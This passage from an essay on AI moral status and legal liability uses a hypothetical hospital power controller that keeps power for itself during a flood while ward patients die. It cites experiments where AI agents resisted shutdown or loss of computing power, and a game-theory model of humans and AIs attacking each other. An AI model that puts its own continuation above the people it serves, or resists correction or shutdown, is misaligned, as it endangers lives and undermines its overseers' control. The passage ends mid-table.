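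Writing this down has no effect unless something makes the controller comply. Baum and colleagues list three ways to do that: training the agent to respond to the terms, building limits into the software around it, and placing limits outside it. External limits are the most reliable when nobody knows the controller's priorities. A separate device on the controller's power supply could have held it to 3 kW whatever it had learned, provided the controller had the reduced mode. The wards would then have had power for seven hours and twenty-four minutes, nine minutes longer than the two patients needed.

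Inspection also matters because it can reveal a priority that nobody specified. In a practice flood, each of the controller's adjustments might look sensible even though the controller never reduced its own share of the power. An engineer would see this by plotting that share over ten hours.

This approach also changes who has to answer. According to Baum and colleagues, the person who sets the terms is answerable for the harm even without fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That is fair to a hospital that could test the controller and limit its power, but much less fair if the supplier refused to allow tests and sealed the equipment, since the hospital would then have little real authority over the controller. Such a hospital can still decline to buy. If it buys, it can require a contract that names the person on each side who will explain any death to the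 family, even when nobody is to blame.

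## Could the AI itself hold rights or be held responsible?

If the hospital's controller lets two patients die to keep itself running, and careless managers deserve only part of the blame, the controller may deserve the rest, but only if it is a moral agent. Whether people owe the controller anything, such as electricity, depends on whether it is a moral patient.

### What would make an AI a moral agent?

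*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "agent". In the engineering sense, taken from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, an agent can solve problems, can change its surroundings, and keeps the same goals over time. The hospital's controller would qualify if it could plan a night's power supply and switch the circuits accordingly. In the sense that matters for blame, an agent must also be able to take responsibility for what it does, which may require it to tell right from wrong and act on the difference.

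A moral agent also has to persist. Blaming someone for an act, or holding them to a promise, assumes they are the same person who acted or promised. Language models meet this condition poorly, because one trained model runs as a vast number of short-lived instances on different servers. By the time the families ask about the deaths, the instance that kept the 10 kW may have ended, and the supplier may have replaced the model behind it. Alexander and Simon expect identity to be easier to establish for some robots, such as one that has its own long-term memory and cannot be backed up.

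Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a lower bar in 2004, arguing that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state, and can adapt its own rules. They called such machines accountable but not responsible, and suggested modifying, disconnecting or deleting the ones that do harm. Deborah Johnson argued instead that a computer has no intentions of its own and carries those of the people who design and use it. The controller might already be an agent by Floridi and Sanders's definition, but that gives the families very little. The hospital could disconnect it as it would a faulty pump, and nobody thinks that disconnecting a pump makes the pump answer for the harm.

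Alexander and Simon's possible criteria for a person also include a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to make and keep promises. They judge that no current language model meets the criteria. The experiments on AI agents give this some support. In 40% of the cases where GPT-5 had chosen to put saving people ahead of its own interests, it reversed the choice as the pressure grew. People also break promises under pressure, and GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, so this is weak evidence about whether a machine could be a person, though it is better evidence that a hospital shouldn't rely on an agent's promises.

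### What would make it a moral patient?

Most accounts of moral patients require sentience (the capacity for feelings such as pain) or consciousness (having experiences at all). Researchers disagree about whether a computer could have either. Computational functionalists think the mind is a kind of computation that could run on silicon as well as in a brain, while biological naturalists think feelings and experiences require living tissue. In 2023 a group that included Simon and Bengio found no obvious technical barrier to building a system with the features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. But such a system would be conscious only if one of those theories is right.

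Few people in this debate claim that present systems feel anything. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation concerned with AI consciousness, writes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Anthropic calls the moral status of its model "deeply uncertain".

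Others are more confident that the answer is no. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. It adds that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind for a person's rights, which require a single subject whose good and bad experiences continue over time. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, 2024) goes further and denies that machines are the kind of thing that anyone could grant or refuse rights to.

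Language models imitate human writing, so a message from the controller begging the engineer not to switch it off would be poor evidence of fear. Looking inside the model helps only a little. In April 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that its model has internal representations that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour, but cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything.

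Emergency authority is no evidence that a system can suffer or is a moral agent either, because people decide which systems get it. A load-shedding relay acts alone on matters of life and death, but nobody thinks it is wicked or suffers. A ward patient can suffer but has no authority over the circuits. If the hospital connected the controller to twice as many circuits, the controller's mistakes could kill more people, but it would be no more of a moral agent.

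### Could an AI refuse to be sacrificed?

Even if the controller is a moral patient with an interest in continuing to exist, that interest does not settle whether it may keep its 10 kW. A person may usually refuse to die to save five strangers, but that does not entitle them to take a stranger's oxygen. The controller would be taking power that other people need, so the hospital would have to rank its claim to the battery among theirs.

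That claim would be weak if the controller could restart unharmed. By the earlier figures, switching it off with trained staff available saves 0.26 lives on average. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it never restarts, and that its existence matters as much as a human life. The expected loss is then 0.05 lives, so switching it off is still right. Leaving it on would be better only if the chance of losing it exceeded 26%.

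Copies complicate this calculation. If the supplier ran the controller as thirty separate instances, each with the same value and the same 5% risk, the expected loss would be 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 lives, and the machines would outweigh the patients. Robert Nozick described a version of this problem with his utility monster, an imagined being that gains so much from resources that a rule of maximising happiness would give it everything. Perhaps thirty instances with the same memories should count as one. But until someone can defend a way of counting them, a hospital should not let the number of running instances affect who gets power.

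The controller would be making a real sacrifice if it could keep the basement pumps running only by staying on until the water destroyed it, and no copy existed. Firefighters have to accept serious risks, but nobody expects them to accept certain death, and their duty depends on having taken the job and being free to leave it. A controller that was a moral patient but not a moral agent would have no duties. It would resemble a search dog, whose handler may send it into an unstable building to find survivors but still has to take its suffering into account. The people who kept the controller running would be responsible for that decision and for justifying it.

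If the controller were also a moral agent, its role might oblige it to accept danger, as a firefighter's does, but only if it had been free to refuse the job. A controller that a supplier built for hospitals never had that choice. It could therefore fairly object to an order that would destroy it, but it still wouldn't be entitled to take power from the wards to save itself.

The supplier could train the controller to give up its existence gladly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Alexander and Simon quote, thinks that designing persons to value their lives lightly "arguably makes things worse, not better". That seems right, since the controller's willingness would reflect only what the supplier wanted. But Schwitzgebel's rule against deleting a possible person has an exception for "an emergency with other lives at stake". So even on this generous view of AI rights, the hospital could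 sacrifice the controller to save its patients, though it would have to justify this by the danger to them rather than by the controller's consent.

### What legal personhood does

Legal personhood lets an entity own assets, make contracts and be sued, and it can also separate the entity's debts from its owners' money. Suppose a company with €1 million runs the hospital's controller, and the families win €4 million in court. The company pays its €1 million and goes bankrupt. Its shareholders lose their investment but don't owe the other €3 million.

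According to Hoel and Aguirre, Pope Innocent IV is traditionally credited with the idea of a *persona ficta*, or fictitious person, which he used in a commentary of 1250 to explain how a monastery could hold rights. He stressed that these rights differed in kind from those of human beings, because a monastery has no soul. Lawyers still distinguish natural persons, whose basic rights the state must recognise, from juristic persons such as companies, which the state creates.

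The law can hold a thing liable for harm without making it a full person, as it does with ships. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind researchers and a colleague, describes how a claimant can sue the vessel itself. A court can order the ship's arrest, and if the owners don't appear and settle the claim, it can sell the ship or its cargo to pay. This helps because a ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in another country. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017 for nearly the opposite reason, to protect it. The law recognises the river as a living whole and as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have duties to care for it.

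### The European proposal of 2017

In February 2017 the European Parliament similarly voted, by 396 to 123, to ask the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run. These robots would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution mainly concerned liability, and it also proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

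More than 150 experts objected in a 2018 open letter, arguing that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. One of them, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans, warned that it would erase manufacturers' responsibility. The Commission never proposed such a status. In 2019 an expert group it had appointed concluded that harm from even fully autonomous technology could generally be legally attributed to existing people or companies. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

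The proposal's obvious gap was that an electronic person can pay only from money somebody has given it. If the hospital's controller had insurance for €4 million, the families could just as well claim on a policy held by the hospital or the supplier. Making the controller a legal person would help only if nobody could find either of them.

### American states that exclude AI

Several American states have moved to rule out AI personhood altogether. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

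| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Idaho | A 2022 law prohibits personhood for AI |
| North Dakota | A 2023 law excludes AI from the legal definition of "person" |
| Utah | A 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI |
| Tennessee | A law of April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from "person" |
| Oklahoma | The House passed a bill in March 2026, but it did not become law |
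| Ohio | A bill is pending and unlikely to pass this year |
| Kentucky | A legislator announced a bill in September 2026 |

Tennessee's bill passed its floor votes 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2, and a Senate committee then backed it, but PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* lists no action after the bill reached the Senate's calendar on 21 April. Eger (2026) reports in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* that most of the state's AI bills stalled in that session. HPPR's article of the same title (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, the legislator Maynard, as hoping to bring some of his ideas back.

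Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that no AI system has consciousness or self-awareness. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it by the end of December, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, expects no substantial AI law by then. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel's bill would confirm that AI is not a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). It would also keep people criminally responsible for crimes they commit using AI (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

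Rost complains in The Regulatory Review that these laws close the question permanently, with no expiry date and no scientific review. He proposes a ten-year limit, which is sensible because it would force a new debate. Legislatures can already repeal the laws, so they aren't permanent, but somebody has to raise the matter first. The limit would be most useful for bills like Ohio's, which state a scientific conclusion, because a legislature can't decide whether a machine is conscious the way it can decide who may own property. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which also litigates on behalf of elephants, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers. The case was pending when Rost wrote.

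The laws would change little for the two families, who could not have sued the controller in any state. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", but excluding AI from the definition of "person" doesn't by itself prevent a supplier from arguing that the AI acted unpredictably. California addresses that worry more directly by barring defendants in civil cases from blaming an AI's autonomy.

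### Would personhood make people safer?

The strongest practical case for giving an AI some form of personhood arises when it has no identifiable owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. They suggest treating it like a ship, so that a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

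On this view, personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. A community could let people sue an AI without letting the AI vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. This is attractive because a court could deal with the ownerless agent without settling that question. But the comparison with ships is weaker than it looks, because a ship can be in only one port at a time, while an agent may have copies on servers in several countries and very little money anywhere. Before a court could arrest an agent, somebody would have to keep a register of such agents and be able to find them. This problem doesn't arise in the case of the flooded hospital, because the hospital and its supplier can both be located.

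Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a much larger danger. They expect companies to build AI systems that match people's abilities and pursue goals that people don't share. They argue that present law would put humans and these systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. This table illustrates the dilemma with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

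| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, the humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, the humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring some claims for harm. In a commentary for LawAI, they point out that companies and nation-states already have such rights. If AIs had them too, humans and AIs could make many small trades that benefit both, and a war would end that trade. Suppose trade raises each side's payoff from mutual peace from 3 to 5, and attacking a peaceful partner yields 4. Each side then does better by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same. But a side that expects an attack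 still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

A hospital could apply the same idea on a small scale by promising its controller extra running time after the flood in return for the 10 kW tonight. An enforceable contract would make the promise more credible. But a capable controller would then have a reason to make switching it off more disruptive, because the hospital would offer more to a controller that could cause more trouble. Trade makes most sense with an AI that people can no longer control. While the engineer can still switch the controller off, rewarding it for obeying would weaken an arrangement that already works.

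*Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) also separates rights from consciousness, but treats AI rights partly as a counterweight to companies' power over AI. Pasquale expects the reverse, arguing that the closest precedent for robot rights is corporate rights, which have helped capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters, and that talk of robot rights could shield the industry from accountability. Much depends on who controls the AI. If the supplier can retrain it at will, the AI's right to bring a claim is in practice another right for the supplier.

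### Who would bear the losses?

Limited liability encourages people to invest in useful but risky businesses, but it leaves victims with some of the losses. Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, argues that AI would make this problem much worse. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), starts from the fact that an AI entity costs almost nothing to create.

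Suppose a firm runs controllers in 100 hospitals and has €10 million in capital. If a controller causes €4 million of harm at one hospital, the firm can pay in full. But if the firm has first divided that capital equally among 100 legal persons, each holding one controller, the victims get only €100,000, or 2.5% of what they are owed. According to Zucca, a minimum capital requirement for each entity helps little when owners can split their activity among so many. Even if each entity held a few controllers, the owners would keep most of their protection from liability.

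The entities may also all run on the same model. An insurer can cover 100 hospitals cheaply when their accidents are independent, since only a few are likely to claim in any year. But if a faulty update makes every controller keep its 10 kW, a regional flood could bring dozens of claims in one night. Under current rules, the developer of the faulty model would bear only a small part of the loss, so it has too little reason to prevent such losses.

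Ordinary capital rules may miss such disasters. Insurance regulation often requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200 (a 99.5% probability of surviving any given year). A shared failure that happens once in 400 years can fall outside that limit. A developer that halved the likelihood of such a failure would then not reduce the capital it must hold, even though the change might save many lives. Zucca would add up liability across all entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to pay for those defects.

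He concludes that limited liability for AI could work under those conditions. Hoel and Aguirre would not allow AI-run companies at all. They report that Delaware is exploring a type of single-member company run entirely by an AI agent. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined his own idea of "non-human corporations". Brakel (2026) cites this in *Should AIs be people too?* as a sign of growing support.

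Hoel and Aguirre mainly fear a slippery slope. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on American elections, and an AI in charge of a company could use all of them. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) adds that AIs with the right to vote could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. People have sued ships for centuries without ships gaining the vote, but Hoel argues that AIs are easier to mistake for people and, unlike ships or rivers, can argue for their own rights. That makes the slippery slope a real concern, although a law can still let courts seize an AI's assets without giving it political rights.

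Their recommendations are useful even to someone who doubts the slippery slope. They want a natural person in control of every AI system, a register of systems, decisions that people can read in court, and networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. A hospital could follow the last recommendation by choosing a simple controller that nobody has reason to think can suffer. A controller that follows a fixed rule based on the battery level surely meets that standard, but nobody can certify that a complicated one does without an agreed theory of consciousness.

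### Suspension and deletion

The last objection to AI rights is that they would make it illegal to turn off a dangerous system. Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, have raised this worry. Alexander and Simon reply that an AI could have strong rights and still have a compulsory off-switch. They don't recommend building such an AI, and would accept a ban as the first choice, but they ask what the law should do if somebody builds one anyway.

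A state may dissolve an AI that is only a juristic person, just as it may dissolve a company it created. An AI that qualifies as a natural person is a harder case. Alexander and Simon assume that it would have a right to continued existence, comparable to a human being's right to life. Deleting it would infringe that right, but suspending it would not, as long as someone preserves both its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its state (the record of what it was doing when it stopped). The suspended AI feels nothing and can later carry on from the same point, so suspension only deprives it of liberty for a time.

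Courts already let governments restrict liberty to protect other people. A state may quarantine someone with a dangerous infection or commit someone to a psychiatric hospital, even if the person has done nothing wrong. The restriction must be proportionate, so the state must use the least restrictive means that will achieve its purpose. American courts also weigh the person's interest against the government's, and consider how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and whether more safeguards would help. Alexander and Simon think that an AI's case for avoiding suspension would usually be weaker than a person's, because a suspended AI would not live through the lost time as a prisoner does.

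They propose that a trusted monitoring system without personhood could suspend a dangerous AI immediately. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, with a representative the AI had chosen beforehand speaking for it. The government would have to justify the suspension periodically, because an endless suspension amounts to deletion. These protections could also make the AI less inclined to resist, since it would have less to lose from being switched off.

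That last claim is plausible but uncertain. In the SurvAIval experiments, agents blocked fewer outcomes when they faced restriction instead of permanent deletion. But they resisted giving up computing power more often than they resisted shutdown, so a promise to restart them would not remove every reason for resistance. The promise also has to be believable. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which shows that storage is affordable, but a small supplier's successor might not keep such a promise after a bankruptcy.

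The hospital's controller is almost certainly not a natural person, but suppose it were. On the night of the flood, with trained staff at the panel, the hospital may still switch it off, because the ward patients could die, while the controller would lose a few hours of activity. There is no time for a hearing, and quarantine law allows the authorities to act first in an urgent case and hold the review afterwards.

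The controller's representative could ask for the 3 kW mode as a less restrictive measure than full suspension. With trained staff, that mode saves 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 lives in intensive care but loses 0.15 on the wards, an average net loss of 0.03 lives per flood, or about one extra death every 33 floods. A court would be unlikely to accept even that small a loss to spare a machine a few hours of something like dreamless sleep. If the staff were untrained, the controller would stay on in the 3 kW mode for the patients' sake, and its rights would not affect the decision.

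The controller's rights would change how the hospital switches it off. Cutting the power suddenly could erase its state, so the engineer should let it save its work first. If saving takes two minutes at 10 kW, it uses a third of a kilowatt-hour, enough to power the wards for 24 seconds. The hospital should also keep a copy in another building, since a suspended controller in a flooded basement might never restart. Neither precaution could justify delaying the engineer if a patient's power supply were about to fail. But both require so little that a hospital might take them even if the controller had no rights, because after the flood it will need a working controller and a record of what happened.

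## Who pays, and can anyone be punished?

The families of the two ward patients who died in the seventh hour may want compensation, an explanation or a conviction. The controller owns nothing, so it can't pay them, but they can sue the company that made it and the hospital that used it. A prosecutor can charge the people involved and, in many countries, the companies too. What a family has to prove depends on the legal basis of the claim, and most of the evidence about an AI system is on the defendants' computers.

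### Negligence

California's basic rule is that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill about AI. A family suing for negligence must therefore show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the death.

American judges sometimes measure care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a sunken barge. Under the formula, someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. By the earlier figures, a hospital with untrained staff keeps the controller on and can expect 12 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.74 deaths per flood. With trained staff, it switches the controller off and can expect 12 × 0.04 = 0.48. Training therefore saves 0.26 lives per flood. If such a flood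 comes once in 50 years and a court values a life at $10 million, training is worth 0.26 ÷ 50 × $10 million = $52,000 a year. A hospital that refused to spend $20,000 a year on drills would be careless by this measure.

It is harder to prove that the maker of a learned controller was careless, because the mistake may lie in how the company trained it, and the only evidence of that would be in the company's records.

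A claim can fail for lack of causation even when the maker was obviously careless. Suppose the controller fails in one simulated flood in 200, and the maker ran no simulations. A careful maker might have run 50. But 50 simulations would miss the fault 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰), so the family can't show that proper testing would probably have saved the patient.

### Defective design

A design defect claim concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct. California's Supreme Court set out two tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, the family only has to prove that the design caused the death, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

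The second test fits the hospital case better, since few people have any expectation of how a power controller should behave in a flood. The family could point to the 3 kW reduced mode, which by the earlier figures saves 0.23 more lives per flood than full operation, whether or not the staff are trained. It would also have kept the wards supplied until the boat arrived. The maker would struggle to justify a fixed 10 kW draw unless a reduced mode was impractical.

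In many other American states, the family has to propose a reasonable alternative design. That is easy if the alternative is a power limit, but much harder if the only alternative is to train the system differently. An expert might have to retrain the system to show that the new version would have behaved better, and the maker could reply that it would fail in other situations.

American courts have not settled whether software on its own counts as a product. A controller sold as a cabinet of switches is more clearly a product. California's courts treat hospitals as service providers rather than sellers of equipment, so a claim that the controller's design was defective would usually succeed only against its maker.

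### An employer's liability for its agents

An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If the duty engineer carelessly left the controller on full power, the family must prove that she was negligent and that she was doing her job at the time, but it doesn't have to prove that the managers were at fault.

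This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because it makes an employer pay for a wrong that somebody else committed, and the law does not recognise the controller as able to commit one. If every person involved was careful, the hospital is not liable under the rule. Some legal scholars would close this gap by treating the AI as if it were an employee and asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent. That would help with opaque systems, because the family would have to prove only what the controller did, not why. But the comparison can be strained, because the controller needs 10 kW to keep running and a human engineer has no equivalent need.

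Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply just as well to a hospital's AI controller.

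Companies are usually not vicariously liable for independent contractors. If the supplier's own staff ran the controller remotely, the family might have to sue the supplier for the staff's mistakes.

### Strict liability

Product claims are often called strict because the family need not prove carelessness, though they must still prove a defect. A stricter rule applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where the victim only has to prove that the activity caused the harm. An opaque system causes much less difficulty under that rule.

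Courts have not extended this rule to hospital software, and it would be odd to call a controller abnormally dangerous if it makes patients safer overall. If a hospital had to pay for every death the controller caused, then by the earlier figures for untrained staff it would owe compensation for 0.5 deaths per flood and get no credit for the 1.2 lives saved. The hospital might then decide not to install the controller.

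That is a real drawback, but the ward patients can reasonably reply that the hospital put them at risk while intensive care got the benefit. It therefore seems fair for everyone who gains from the controller to share the cost of compensating its victims, and insurance can spread that cost.

### Does a sudden emergency excuse a programmed response?

In 1941 an armed robber jumped into a New York taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked and leapt out, and the empty cab rolled onto the sidewalk and injured a mother and her two children. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation*, the court held that the driver was not negligent, because the law doesn't require a man with a gun at his back to think calmly.

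In California, a defendant who relies on the sudden-emergency doctrine must prove that the emergency was sudden and unexpected and put someone in immediate danger, that the defendant did not cause it, and that the defendant acted as a reasonably careful person would have in the same situation. It doesn't matter if a different choice later turns out to have been safer. Several American states have dropped the separate jury instruction on sudden emergencies because the ordinary standard of care already takes the circumstances into account.

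The doctrine should protect a duty engineer who has seconds to choose between two alarms, but not the company that programmed the controller's response. The company had months to think and could consult doctors, and because it sold the controller for use in emergencies, it can hardly claim that a flood was unexpected. The doctrine excuses panic, and the controller does not panic, although it reacts quickly. The necessity defence raises a similar difficulty when someone writes a rule in advance.

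A company doesn't need a special doctrine for emergencies that surprise even careful designers, because it already has a defence to negligence if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the event. If its technicians had to send the controller a repair during the flood, with patients in danger, they would have as good a claim to the doctrine as the hospital's engineer, but only for what they did that night.

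### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers both the controller's maker and the hospital.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Supporters wanted to rule it out before companies spent years testing it in court. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would bar any evidence about the AI, including evidence of what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and who else was at fault. The final law expressly allows evidence on all three, along with any other defence.

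The maker could therefore still argue that the patients would have died anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the controller's behaviour, or that the hospital was more at fault because it never trained its staff. It could also rely on a legal time limit or an immunity.

The law does not accept "the controller did it by itself" as a defence, but a defendant in a negligence case may still be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what the controller would do. The two arguments are similar, and judges will have to decide how to distinguish them. Published experiments on self-protection by AI agents should help families argue that the behaviour was foreseeable.

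AB 316 rules out a bad excuse but doesn't help the family prove its case. CITED, a Californian technology group that supported the bill, stressed that plaintiffs would have the same burden of proof as before. The law also doesn't give the family the maker's training records.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does more to address the problem of proof. It replaces rules from 1985 and holds manufacturers liable, even if they were not at fault, when a defective product kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

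A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For products, this largely answers the claim that nobody is liable for what a learning machine does.

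Several other rules fit the hospital's controller. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, a court must consider its failure to do so. A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection could also be defective, and a flood may well cut that connection. A warning in the manual doesn't make an unsafe product safe. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the family can't win just by showing that a competitor sold a controller with a 3 kW mode.

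The family must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the court can help in three ways:

- **Disclosure:** Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, in a form that people can understand. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect:** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
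- **Presumed cause:** If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the death. It doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

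The rule about broken safety requirements will be weaker at first. According to the recitals, it covers products that lack the logging equipment required by law. But the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include logging, won't apply to critical infrastructure until December 2027. Until then, a controller that kept no record of the flood would not yet be breaking the AI Act's logging rule.

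Manufacturers also keep some defences. They can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless it came from software, updates or learning algorithms that they still control. They can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance.

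### When the directive starts, and which states are late

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The original text applied the new rules to products first sold or used after that date and the old rules to those from before it, so neither would have covered a controller first sold on 9 December. Under a May 2026 correction, the new rules now apply to products first sold or used after 8 December.

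Older controllers stay under the 1985 rules. But under the recitals, a controller counts as a new product from the moment an update or its own continuous learning substantially changes it. A controller bought in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules through learning alone, and families and makers will probably argue over when the substantial change happened.

The law firm Reed Smith's summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), covers all 27 EU states. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) covers central and south-eastern Europe up to late November. Germany's parliament passed its product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

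| Latest known position | States |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Not yet passed in late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania |
| Draft law in the summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps in the summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known progress in the summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

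Some of the states in the last three rows may have acted since. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament passes it after the deadline.

If a state is late in putting the directive into national law, a family normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, because directives bind governments. Judges must still read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the family might be able to claim damages from the state for its delay. Both routes are slower and less certain than suing the manufacturer under a national law that implements the directive.

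The result will also differ between states that finish on time. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. The directive allows this. Finland and Sweden also propose gentler wording for the rule on excessive difficulty, which might make the presumptions easier to obtain there. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that wording.

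### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new rules mostly concern manufacturers. A claim against the hospital for using the controller carelessly still depends on each country's negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's or user's carelessness had caused what the AI did.

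The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). It withdrew the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European business more competitive.

The dispute resumed after AI agents from American companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in a European Parliament debate on 22 October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act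 already gives Europe a full set of rules.

The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, counted the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

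Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but the fines go into public funds, not to a dead patient's family. Van Sparrentak's comparison, though, leaves out how much the product liability directive will already do, since it treats defective software much like a defective charger. Her point about testing is stronger, because a company that never sells its experimental agent may fall outside the directive. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a business whose computers the agent damages can't. The ward patients' families have a narrower reason to want the withdrawn rules back. Those rules would have helped with the claim against the hospital.

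### One family's claim in California and in the EU

Suppose the controller's priority emerged in training. Suppose also that the hospital is private and had trained its staff, but that its managers installed the controller without testing it. In the European version, the maker first sold this controller in January 2027, in a state that has passed its law.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
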